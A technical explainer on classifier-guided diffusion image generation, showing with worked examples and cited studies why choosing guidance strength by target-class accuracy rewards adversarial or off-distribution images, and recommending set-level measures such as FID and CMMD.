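# Why choosing image-generator settings by classifier accuracy rewards adversarial images, and which measures to use instead

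## Background: guided image generation and how its results are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs. Researchers also use classifiers to steer image generators. As the generator makes a picture, it repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise the classifier's probability for the class the user wants. The person running the generator chooses the guidance strength, a number that sets the size of these adjustments.

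Guidance strength can be chosen by generating images at several strengths and keeping the strength at which a classifier labels the most images correctly. This method favours images that get the right label without looking like real members of the class. Other measures compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and a newer one is the CLIP maximum mean discrepancy (CMMD).

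### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

The generators in question are diffusion models, which learn from pictures that their developers have deliberately spoiled. The developers take a training image x₀, pick a noise level t, and mix the image with random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε

At low noise levels the image is slightly grainy, and at the highest level it is almost entirely noise. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the noise level t and predicts the added noise ε. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

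Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the sampler (the procedure that produces an image from the trained network) uses the network to estimate the noise component and moves to a slightly cleaner picture (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*). The ImageNet models in that paper took 250 steps per image, or 25 with a faster sampler. The early steps settle the coarse layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

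The noise prediction has a second meaning, on which all of guidance rests. Think of every possible picture as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value, and let p(x) be the probability density of real images in that space. It is high in the small regions where photographs lie and close to zero almost everywhere else. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x): an arrow at each point, giving the small change to the picture that raises its log-density fastest. For noisy images the score is just the predicted noise with its sign reversed and rescaled, −ε(xₜ, t)/σₜ. A network that can predict noise therefore supplies the score at every noise level, although nobody ever has to calculate p itself. (This technical sense of "score" has nothing to do with the marks that evaluators give to finished images.)

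Turning the mixing formula around gives the clean-image estimate, the model's guess, partway through sampling, at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ · ε(xₜ, t)) / √αₜ

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this quantity as a conditional mean. It approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Early in sampling, many different images fit, so their average is blurry. Near the end, the possible images barely differ, so the estimate is close to the final image.

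### Steering towards a class

A model of p(x) produces any kind of image. Someone who wants corgis needs p(x | y), the density of images given the class y, and Bayes' rule connects the two: p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y). Take logarithms, then gradients with respect to x. The term p(y) does not depend on the picture, so it drops out:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The identity holds at every noise level. The diffusion model already supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the direction in which the picture becomes more likely to be a corgi, and a classifier can estimate it. Guidance adds this second term during sampling, without retraining the diffusion model. The network that provides the term is called the guiding classifier.

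In practice people multiply the classifier term by the guidance strength s:

∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(y | x)

This is the score of a density proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ. At s = 0 there is no steering, and at s = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Above 1, the exponent sharpens the classifier term. Suppose two images are equally probable under p(x), and the classifier gives one of them a probability of 0.9 for the class and the other 0.6. The density favours the first by 1.5 to 1 at s = 1 and by about 58 to 1 at s = 10. However, the formula only roughly describes the sampler's output. Lai and colleagues show that a sampler following the sharpened score does not in general draw from the sharpened density, even if every score is exact.

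Theory recommends s = 1 for sampling from the class, but Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, note that practitioners typically go higher, accepting less variety in exchange for more convincing individual images. Dhariwal and Nichol needed larger values to get images that matched the class. When they guided an unconditional ImageNet model at strength 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class to a human viewer. Larger strengths fixed this and raised the classifier's probabilities to nearly 100%. Their "Pembroke Welsh corgi" samples are unconvincing at strength 1 and mostly recognisable at strength 10. Stronger guidance was the right fix there, but a fairly high classifier probability at strength 1 had not guaranteed a good image.

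### Where the guidance term comes from

Classifier guidance, the original method, uses a classifier trained on noisy images. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) describes the usual way to train it, which is to add noise to labelled images at every level, give the classifier both the noisy image and the noise level, and minimise the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the true label receives a low probability. The classifier can then be applied directly to xₜ at any step. The drawback is the extra training, much of it on images so noisy that the class is hard to make out. Sahu and colleagues also prove that a classifier can label images accurately and still have the wrong gradients, so accurate predictions don't guarantee good guidance.

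Training-free guidance doesn't need a specially trained classifier. It uses an ordinary one trained only on clean images. At each step the sampler computes the clean-image estimate, passes it to the classifier, and traces the gradient back through both networks to the noisy image. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that this departs from Bayes' rule. The exact term averages the classifier's output over all the clean images that could underlie the noisy one, whereas the training-free version applies the classifier once, to the average of those images. The advantage is that the method can use any suitable pretrained network, and it also works for conditions such as layout, style or a particular face. Shen and colleagues also find it more prone than classifier guidance to gradients that raise the classifier's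 score for a class without bringing the image closer to that class.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) guides sampling without a classifier. It trains one diffusion model that sometimes receives the class label and sometimes a blank in its place, so the model can predict noise both with and without the label. Sampling combines the two predictions as (1 + w) · ε(x, y) − w · ε(x), which exaggerates the difference the label makes; w = 0 leaves the conditional model unchanged. Ho and Salimans developed the method partly because following a classifier's gradient can resemble an adversarial attack on that classifier. They wondered whether this alone explained why classifier guidance scored well on classifier-based measures, among which they count FID. Their method showed a similar trade-off between quality and variety without an image classifier, so such results are possible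 without an adversarial attack, though classifier guidance may still produce them that way in any given case.

### Adversarial and off-distribution images

The attack Ho and Salimans had in mind is well studied. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a classifier labelled correctly, computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, and changed every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that increased the error. In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the altered photograph still looks like a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

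Simple classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction worst for the classifier, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that amount. They argue that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

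An adversarial image usually means an existing image that has been altered to fool a classifier. A guided sampler starts from noise and has no original image to alter, so this report uses the term slightly more broadly, for any image that a classifier assigns to a class for reasons a person would not accept. The image may look like something else, or like nothing in particular.

An image is off-distribution when it is unlike anything the real data would produce, meaning that p(x), the density above, is close to zero there. Many papers use "off-manifold" for much the same thing. A classifier is trained on real images, and this training puts little constraint on its output for off-distribution ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on naturally occurring data but are exposed as a façade at improbable points. An off-distribution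 image is not necessarily adversarial. For example, a screen of random static is off-distribution, but it is adversarial only if some classifier confidently labels it a corgi.

### Judging images singly or as a set

Target-class accuracy is the share of finished images that a checking classifier assigns to the requested class. The classifier labels each image separately, and the calculation uses no real images.

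FID and CMMD compare a set of generated images with a reference set of real ones. A pretrained network, called the feature extractor, turns each image into a vector, and the measure is a distance between the two collections of vectors. Neither measure scores individual images, and a lower distance is better.

In an extreme case, a generator might produce the same excellent picture for every corgi request. Its classifier accuracy may well be 100%, but the distance between its pictures and a varied set of real corgi photos will be large. However, a set-level distance cannot identify which pictures in a batch are bad.

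FID has been the default measure for years. Dhariwal and Nichol chose it as their main measure because it responds to both quality and variety, though they conceded that the available measures are imperfect proxies. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated radiology images, reports that FID is still the most frequently used measure in medical image synthesis. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) introduced CMMD, which replaces FID's feature extractor, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, with CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and also uses a different distance. The paper calls human raters the gold standard for judging generated images, but raters are expensive, especially when there are many settings to compare, so most evaluation relies on automatic measures.

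### Goodhart's law and the choice of a setting

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in an article on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The measure is a proxy, something easy to compute that stands in for a goal that is hard to compute. For a guided generator, target-class accuracy is the proxy for the goal of producing images that look like real members of the class and are about as varied.

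*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and two of them are useful here. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. If a basketball team picks players by height alone, for example, the tallest candidates are probably good but unlikely to be the best. Checking classifiers make ordinary mistakes, so some regressional Goodhart is unavoidable. Extremal Goodhart, the more serious risk for guided images, occurs when optimisation pushes cases outside the range in which proxy and goal were correlated. A classifier's labels agree with people's on photographs, but strong guidance can produce pictures that are very unlike photographs.

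Optimising a proxy does not make failure certain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the discrepancy between proxy and goal as a quantity, and finds that the harm from optimising the proxy can depend heavily on how that discrepancy varies with the goal. It would be unwise to assume the harm will be small in guided generation, because the optimisation happens twice. The sampler raises a classifier's probability for the intended class in each image, and then a person who selects by accuracy picks the guidance strength at which a classifier most often predicts that class.

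Guidance strength has a large effect on FID and recall. Dhariwal and Nichol measured FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels for a model that already took class labels as input. It was 10.94 without guidance, 4.59 at strength 1 and 9.11 at strength 10. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32 over the same settings. For their model without class labels, the FIDs were 26.21, 33.03 and 12.00, so strength 1 gave the best FID for one model and the worst for the other. A strength taken from another paper is therefore a weak guide, and anyone with a generator, a guiding classifier and a class in mind has to generate images at a range of strengths and choose one.

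## How a guided sampler comes to fool its classifier

### One guided step

Suppose a training-free sampler is partway through a picture of a corgi, and its current image xₜ is still noisy. The next step has three parts:

1. The sampler computes the clean-image estimate x̂₀ and passes it to the guiding classifier, which returns log p(y | x̂₀), the log-probability of "corgi".
2. The sampler differentiates this number with respect to xₜ. Working backwards through the classifier gives the change to x̂₀ that raises the log-probability fastest. Working backwards through the diffusion network turns that into a change to xₜ.
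3. The sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and adds the gradient, multiplied by the guidance strength s.

Without the denoising, this procedure would only change the picture to raise the classifier's output, as gradient-based attacks do. The panda attack took a single step. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps and after each one bring the picture back to within a fixed distance of the original photograph. Shen and colleagues also liken guidance to these attacks. A guided sampler takes many small steps too, often about a hundred, but it has no original photograph to stay close to. Only the diffusion model pulls the picture back towards realistic images. Some researchers add the same gradient term to make adversarial images for studying how classifiers fail.

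The diffusion model also limits the classifier's gradient itself, before the sampler adds it. Shen and colleagues show that backpropagating through the diffusion network multiplies this gradient by the covariance of the clean images that could underlie xₜ, up to a factor set by the noise level. If all of those images have a smooth sky in one corner, the covariance for speckle there is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would add speckle. An exact diffusion model would therefore filter out many of the pixel patterns that attacks rely on. A trained network only approximates this filter, and a large s amplifies the patterns it fails to remove.

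Collins, French and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *NatADiff* that the two forces on the sampler tend to balance at adversarial images. The diffusion model keeps the picture near natural images, while an ordinary classifier's gradient pushes it towards the nearest region that the classifier assigns to the requested class. Adversarial images often lie imperceptibly close to natural ones, so that region may well consist of them. The sampler would then produce a coherent picture of something other than the requested class, with a faint pattern that makes the classifier give it the requested label. In their example, an image generated with the classifier's gradient hardly differs from one generated without it.

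Strong guidance can also produce distorted images with no recognizable subject. The three main explanations for why guided images fall outside the distribution of real images are problems with the classifier's gradients, problems with the clean-image estimate, and the use of a single estimate where the exact formula requires an average.

### The classifier's gradients

Shen and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to argue that an ordinary classifier has less regular gradients than one trained on noisy images. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K·d. A small K rules out the sudden jumps in output that adversarial images depend on.

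Take a loss ℓ(x) whose size never exceeds C, and average it over Gaussian noise:

ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + σₜ · ε) over ε

In Shen and colleagues' argument, ℓ represents the ordinary classifier and ℓ̂ the noise-trained one. They prove that ℓ̂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most C·√(2/π)/σₜ, or about 0.8·C/σₜ, even if ℓ has none. Averaging over noisy copies flattens a narrow spike in the loss because few of the copies land on it.

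The result assumes that the loss is bounded, but the usual classification loss, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. It also assumes that a noise-trained classifier's loss equals the average of an ordinary classifier's loss. A real noise-trained classifier learns to label noisy images, and its loss need not equal that average. The guarantee also weakens as the noise falls. The limit rises from about 0.8·C at σₜ = 1 to 80·C at σₜ = 0.01, so it offers little protection late in sampling, when the sampler is filling in detail. A Lipschitz constant also limits only the size of a gradient, not its direction. The proposition therefore gives good reason to expect noise training to help, but it doesn't show how bad an ordinary classifier's gradients are in practice.

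Shen and colleagues ran a visual test without a diffusion model, which isolates the classifier's effect. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced pictures that resembled the birds, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images, produced nothing recognisable. A classifier trained to resist attacks gave the clearest pictures, so noise training is only a partial remedy. The test covers only two classes and relies on visual judgement.

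Another test used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards "indigo bird" and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. The loss on 100 real photographs of the class served as a comparison. The loss ended low in both a successful run and a failed one, so anyone judging by loss alone would have counted the failed run as a success.

To fix this, they average the gradient over random shifts, resizings, colour changes and cut-outs of the clean-image estimate. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions tends to cancel out, while a real bird's shape remains. With ten such transformations, the bird's colour and shape began to appear in ResNet-50's gradient pictures. When they generated faces from sketches, FID fell from 52.18 with the method they had built on to 41.26 with their own. But they also changed the size of the guidance steps, so smoother gradients may explain only part of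 the improvement.

### The clean-image estimate

Even a good classifier needs a reasonable picture to work on. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that many diffusion models supply a poor one, especially early in sampling. They write the noisy image as

z = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

Here t is the weight on the clean image, so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean image, the reverse of the convention used so far. Developers can train the network to predict the noise ε, the clean image x, or the "velocity" v = x − ε. The sampler then rearranges the formula to estimate the clean image.

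| Network predicts | Clean-image estimate | Factor multiplying the network's error | Factor at t = 0.05 | Factor at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | (z − (1 − t) · ε̂) / t | (1 − t)/t | 19 | 1 |
| Velocity | z + (1 − t) · v̂ | 1 − t | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Clean image | the network's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first factor comes from substituting the mixing formula into the estimate, which gives x̂ = x + ((1 − t)/t) · (ε − ε̂). At t = 0.05, the real image has a weight of only 0.05 in the mix. To recover it, the sampler subtracts the predicted noise and divides by 0.05, which magnifies any error in the prediction. The classifier then computes its gradient on a distorted image while the sampler is setting the layout.

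Lee and Lee also add up the errors over a whole run. If the network's error has the same constant size throughout, the total is proportional to −ln t₀ − (1 − t₀) for noise prediction and to 1 − t₀ for direct prediction of the clean image, where t₀ is the starting value of t. The noise-prediction total grows without limit as t₀ approaches zero, but slowly. It is about 2.0 at t₀ = 0.05 and 5.9 at t₀ = 0.001, while the direct-prediction total is roughly 1 in both cases.

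Near t = 0 the input is almost entirely noise, so the noise is much easier to predict than the clean image. At t = 0.05, an ideal noise predictor would have exactly one-nineteenth of the error of an ideal clean-image predictor. Converting its output to a clean-image estimate would multiply that error by 19, and the two predictors would give the same estimate. The factor of 19 therefore does harm only to the extent that a real network predicts the noise less accurately than the ideal predictor.

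Lee and Lee cite evidence that real networks fall short at high noise. They also argue that errors in predicting noise grow with the number of pixel values, because noise varies independently in each one. Errors in predicting images, they say, grow with the much smaller number of ways real images vary. Velocity prediction has the smaller factor at every step, so they need this second argument to rank direct prediction above it.

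They also estimate that at t = 0.01 an adversarial gradient is about 10,000 times more probable with noise prediction than with direct prediction. This figure comes from a scaling argument, not from counting adversarial gradients. The argument assumes that the probability is proportional to the square of how strongly the clean-image estimate responds to changes in the noisy image, and that the networks' own sensitivities are similar and close to 1. Under these assumptions, the ratio is 1/t². Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio taken literally would mean that direct prediction gives an adversarial gradient at most once in 10,000 times. The calculation supports the claim that noise prediction is more fragile at high noise, but it doesn't establish how much more fragile.

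Lee and Lee measured the effect in a crossed-lines experiment, where the right answer is known. The data are points scattered closely around two lines that cross in a plane, one line per class. They placed this plane inside spaces of 2 to 512 dimensions. In each space they trained three small networks that differed only in what they predicted, and a separate classifier to guide them. They then generated 10,000 samples per network, guided towards one class at strength 10, and counted a sample as on the line if its distance from the line was below the 95th percentile for real points.

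| Network predicts | On the line, 2 dimensions | On the line, 512 dimensions | Given the target label, 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8% | 0.5% | 56.6% |
| Velocity | 96.2% | 21.5% | 87.3% |
| Clean image | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |

In the velocity results for 512 dimensions, the classifier gave the target label to 87.3% of the samples, but only 21.5% were on the line, so at least 65.8% of all samples got the label despite being off the line. When Lee and Lee replaced the lines with two semicircles, the shares on the curve in 512 dimensions were 0.0%, 11.2% and 85.8%, in the same order.

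It is less clear that guidance caused the collapse. These figures all come from guidance strength 10, with no unguided samples for comparison. The networks are 256 units wide, and a noise predictor must reproduce noise in 512 dimensions, so it may generate badly even without guidance. Lee and Lee cite an earlier ImageNet test in which, under identical training on raw pixels, noise prediction reached an FID of 372 and direct prediction 8.6. Lee and Lee also used a single random seed. The share for direct prediction fell to 72.4% in 128 dimensions and then recovered in 512, which suggests that chance plays a sizeable part. They find the same ranking among large pretrained models guided towards bird species, but those models differ in more than what they predict.

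Staying on the line is also an incomplete test, because samples can all lie in a plausible place and still be spread quite differently from the data. Real points would score 95% by construction, so a score of 100% means the samples cluster more tightly around the line than real data do. In 8 dimensions, direct prediction put 99.9% of its samples on the line and velocity prediction put 97.5%. Yet the velocity samples matched the real points of the class better overall, with a maximum mean discrepancy (the type of distance CMMD uses) of 0.012, against 0.054 for direct prediction.

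### One estimate in place of an average

Guided samples can be too tightly bunched even when the classifier and the diffusion model are both perfect. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows this for guidance by any reward r(x), a number that the sampler tries to raise. The sampler is meant to draw from a density proportional to p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)), where λ sets the strength of the guidance. If the reward is the classifier's log-probability and λ = s, this is the sharpened density p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ described earlier.

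Exact guidance again requires an average over the possible clean images. Here the average is of exp(λ · r), and the guidance term is the gradient of its logarithm. Computing this average is usually impractical, so many methods estimate it from one or a few sampled clean images.

In the simplest case the whole calculation fits on a page. Let the data be a single number with a Gaussian distribution of mean μ and variance v, and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at x = a. At a given step, the clean values that fit the noisy one also have a Gaussian distribution. Its mean m is the clean-image estimate, and its variance c measures the remaining uncertainty. Averaging exp(−λ(x − a)²) over this distribution gives, apart from a constant,

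exp(−λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λc))

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to the noisy value, writing m′ for the rate at which m changes with it:

exact guidance = −2λ(m − a) · m′ / (1 + 2λc)

With one sampled clean value in place of the average, the guidance term is on average

approximate guidance = −2λ(m − a) · m′

This is also the gradient of the reward at the clean-image estimate, so for this reward the approximation is the same as the training-free step described above. This step is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λc. The excess is greatest at the start, when c is large, and disappears at the end, when c reaches zero.

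Dandapanthula and Boffi solve for the final distributions, assuming a particular noise schedule under which the exact method reaches its target. Exact guidance gives a variance of v/(1 + 2λv), and the approximation gives v · exp(−2λv), which shrinks far faster as λ grows. For one of their numerical tests they used v = 0.5, λ = 3, a data mean of 0 and a reward that peaks at 2.5. Early guidance is then four times too strong. Along the axis that points towards the peak, their formulas give these results:

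| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exact guidance | 1.88 | 0.125 |
| Approximate guidance | 3.07 | 0.025 |

The approximate samples have a fifth of the correct variance, and their mean is past the point of highest reward. It overshoots because an early estimate is an average, which lies closer to the centre of the data than the sampler's final value. Steering that average to 2.5 therefore pushes the final value past 2.5. A typical sample is 4.3 standard deviations from the original mean, compared with 2.7 under exact guidance. The samples are this far off-distribution even though the reward is smooth and the model of the data is exact.

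Exact guidance also moves and narrows the distribution, because the sharpened density is narrower than the data. Ho and Salimans computed that density for three Gaussian classes and found that stronger guidance pushed each class away from the others and into a smaller region. The approximation causes only the movement and narrowing beyond this, so a very high s would produce unrepresentative samples even with an exact sampler.

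Drawing more clean samples at each step helps very little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, in this Gaussian setting, using k samples instead of one can shift the results by at most a constant times √(log k). They propose reward damping instead, which divides out the excess:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λc), with c = v(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²v)

Here too, t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished sample. In the numerical example, λₜ starts at 0.75, reaches 1 halfway through and ends at 3. Varying λₜ in this way recovers the exact result for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, without extra computation. Image data are not Gaussian and have no single variance v, so users have to tune v as another setting.

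Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the average blue value minus the red and green values. With this reward, undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. Another reward favoured brightness inside a circle in the top-right corner, and undamped guidance increased it by removing a welder from the scene. Both rewards are plain arithmetic on pixel values, so the damage cannot come from a neural classifier's irregular gradients. But the evidence is a few example images, and damping weakens the early guidance, so some of the improvement may come from steering less. In the Gaussian case, though, a lower constant λ cannot reproduce the exact result.

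The approximation also works poorly when the data form separate clusters, as different kinds of animal might. Exact guidance can steer a sample early on towards a distant cluster with a higher reward. The approximation relies on a single sampled clean image, which usually belongs to the cluster that the sampler is already approaching, so distant clusters have almost no influence. Dandapanthula and Boffi give an extreme example with two equally common clusters and a reward that is constant on each side of the midpoint between them. The reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so approximate guidance leaves the samples split evenly between the clusters, however much higher the reward is in one of them.

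Something similar could happen with a classifier. If the sampler is heading for a cat when the user asked for a corgi, the gradient mostly reflects small changes that would make that cat score higher as a corgi. These changes lead towards the pockets of adversarial images that Collins and colleagues describe.

### Telling the explanations apart

These faults can reinforce one another. A bad clean-image estimate gives the classifier an unrealistic picture, on which its gradients are probably less reliable, and the missing average then makes the early push too strong. But each fault should produce a different kind of failure. Irregular gradients most directly explain a picture of a cat that the classifier labels a corgi. The missing average, on its own, produces samples that go too far towards whatever the reward favours and resemble one another too closely. Errors in the clean-image estimate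 can ruin a sample without fooling the classifier. In 512 dimensions, almost all the noise-prediction samples were off the line, and barely more than half got the target label.

The missing average has the strongest mathematical support as an explanation. It can cause over-optimisation even when every component works correctly, so some is likely in any sampler that applies a classifier to a single clean-image estimate. The exact size of the effect is known only for simple distributions. Shen and colleagues' theory is more idealised, but their gradient pictures are direct evidence that ordinary classifiers give poor directions. The evidence on prediction targets is the hardest to interpret, because the networks that guide badly may also generate badly.

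Replacing an ordinary guiding classifier with a noise-trained one would make three changes at once. A noise-trained classifier works on xₜ directly, so the replacement would remove the clean-image estimate and correct the missing average as well as smooth the gradients. Any improvement could come from any of these changes.

A better experiment would use the crossed lines, where the true density is known. A researcher could calculate the class probabilities, the clean-image estimate and the full average numerically, and run a sampler in which all three are exact. The next runs would replace one exact part at a time with its practical substitute: a trained classifier, a trained diffusion network, or a single estimate in place of the average. Each version would need several random seeds and a range of guidance strengths, including zero to show how well the sampler works unguided. The researcher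 would record both the distance from the line and the spread along it, since a sampler can do well on one and badly on the other. Further runs with two substitutes at once would show whether the faults compound.

If the trained classifier causes most of the damage, the natural remedy is to smooth its gradients. If the trained network causes most of it, but only under guidance, developers should consider having the network predict the clean image directly. If most of the damage remains even with a perfect classifier and network, the guidance schedule needs correcting, and damping is the obvious correction to try.

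## Why choosing settings by accuracy selects those images

Guided generation involves two optimisations. The sampler follows the guiding classifier's gradient, and the experimenter then chooses the setting with the highest target-class accuracy. If a different network measures that accuracy, its gradient plays no part in the sampling, but choosing the best-scoring setting still maximises its output. This second optimisation can select unrepresentative images by itself, even when the checking classifier is as good as it could be.

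### A worked example

Suppose we describe each picture by a single number u, which measures how much the animal looks like a corgi. Among real photographs of corgis, u follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1, 1). Photographs of other dogs are equally common, and their u follows N(−1, 1). The checking classifier labels a picture "corgi" if u > 0, and no other rule based on u makes fewer mistakes. A different classifier guides the image generator, and guidance of strength s produces pictures whose u follows N(s, 1).

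The accuracy at strength s is the probability that a draw from N(s, 1) is above zero. The distance from real corgis can be measured with the Fréchet distance, which FID applies to the features of a neural network. For one-dimensional Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, its square is

d² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Both standard deviations are 1 here, so d² = (s − 1)².

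| Pictures | Accuracy | Squared distance from real corgis |
|---|---|---|
| Real corgis | 84.1% | 0 |
| Generated, s = 0 | 50.0% | 1 |
| Generated, s = 1 | 84.1% | 0 |
| Generated, s = 2 | 97.7% | 1 |
| Generated, s = 3 | 99.9% | 4 |

Between s = 0 and s = 1, stronger guidance improves both figures. Above s = 1, accuracy keeps rising however large s gets, while the pictures become less like real corgis. At s = 3, only 2.3% of the generated pictures have u below 1, compared with half of the real ones, so the less typical corgis have almost disappeared. Because accuracy keeps rising, a person who selects by it will choose the highest strength on the list, or the first one at which every picture in the batch passes.

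The checking classifier worked as intended in this example. It separates corgis from other dogs, and the pictures that are easiest to separate lie farther from the boundary than most real corgis. Accuracy measures how many pictures fall on the correct side of the boundary, regardless of how far past it they are.

Real corgis score only 84.1%, because some of them look like other dogs. A generator score well above this is a warning, because it means the generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. Real classifiers also mislabel some real photographs, so a generator can outscore those too. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, tested three versions of Inception, a standard ImageNet classifier, on ImageNet's validation photographs. The networks labelled 75.6% to 77.7% of them correctly. If one of these networks gave the requested label to 95% of a generator's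 pictures across the same classes, the generator would score more than 17 percentage points above real photographs.

Anyone tuning a generator can test for this by running the checking classifier on real photographs of the target class that it was not trained on. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because with 1,000 pictures and a true accuracy of 84.1%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points.

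### Adding a feature that real images lack

So far the selected pictures are exaggerated corgis, not adversarial images. To get adversarial images, add a second feature v, such as a faint texture that is zero in every real photograph. Training on real photographs does nothing to fix the weight that a classifier puts on v. Suppose the checking classifier happens to label a picture "corgi" when

u + 4v > 0

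On real photographs v = 0, so this rule gives the same labels as u > 0, and no test on such photographs would distinguish the two rules.

Suppose one of the settings leaves u at its unguided distribution, N(0, 1), and gives every picture v = 0.5. The classifier accepts a picture when u + 2 > 0, which happens 97.7% of the time, although these pictures contain no more evidence of a corgi than unguided ones do. Because the two features are independent, the squared Fréchet distance is the sum of the squared distances for each, (0 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 1.25.

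A person selecting by accuracy will pick the adversarial setting over s = 1 with v = 0, which reproduces real corgis perfectly but scores only 84.1%. Again, this doesn't require the checking classifier's gradient. It only requires that one of the settings produces the texture, perhaps because the guiding classifier also responds to it. Trying more settings makes this more likely.

Aiming for the real images' accuracy instead of the maximum would not solve the problem. With v = 0.25, the adversarial images match that accuracy, 84.1%, at a squared distance of 1.06. So although an unusually high accuracy is a reason for suspicion, images with a normal accuracy can also be adversarial.

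Both adversarial settings score poorly on the distance, but it does not show what is wrong with them. The exaggerated corgis at s = 2 have the same 97.7% accuracy as the pictures with v = 0.5 and a similar squared distance (1 compared with 1.25), so telling them apart requires looking at the pictures. The calculation also assumes that the distance depends on v. If it used only u, the squared distance would be 1 for any v.

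Lee and Lee found a similar reversal in a real generator. They guided several models towards 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another to check the results. For one of the models, PixelFlow, accuracy rose with guidance strength. Class FID, which measures distance from real photographs of the species, was 44.1 without classifier guidance, 36.2 at a moderate strength and 47.7 at a high one. Choosing the most accurate of these settings would have given images further from the real photographs than using no classifier guidance.

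The reversal does not always occur. For JiT-H, a model that predicts the clean image directly, class FID fell throughout the tested range, to 30.6 at the highest strength. The danger therefore depends on the generator and on how far the range of settings extends.

### The precedent of the Inception Score

Researchers met this problem before guided diffusion models became common. In 2016 Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score, which evaluates generated images using only the Inception classifier's outputs:

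IS = exp(average over images x of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y | x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x, and p(y) is the average of those lists over the batch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y | x), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y) is large when the batch covers many classes evenly, and H(y | x) is small when the network classifies each image confidently. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

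The Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class, so a generator with one confidently classified picture for each of the thousand classes would get a perfect score. Target-class accuracy is even narrower, because it doesn't measure variety across classes either.

Barratt and Sharma showed how easily unnatural images can reach a high score. For each class, in order, they started from an image and repeatedly changed every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for that class. Images that started as random pixels scored 986.10 after 100 steps. Images that started as the output of a WGAN, an older type of generator, scored 900.15, although they looked no more natural than before. Real ImageNet validation photographs scored only 63 to 66, depending on the network.

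They also gave a one-dimensional example similar to the corgi one. The data come equally from two overlapping normal distributions centred on −1 and 1. The generator with the highest possible Inception Score outputs plus or minus infinity with equal probability. A normal distribution that is far too wide also scores higher than the true data, because most of its samples lie far from the boundary between the classes.

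Salimans and colleagues had already noted that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma observed that researchers were using the score to decide when to stop training, which settings to use and even which network design to adopt. In their view, this indirectly pushes models towards adversarial examples too.

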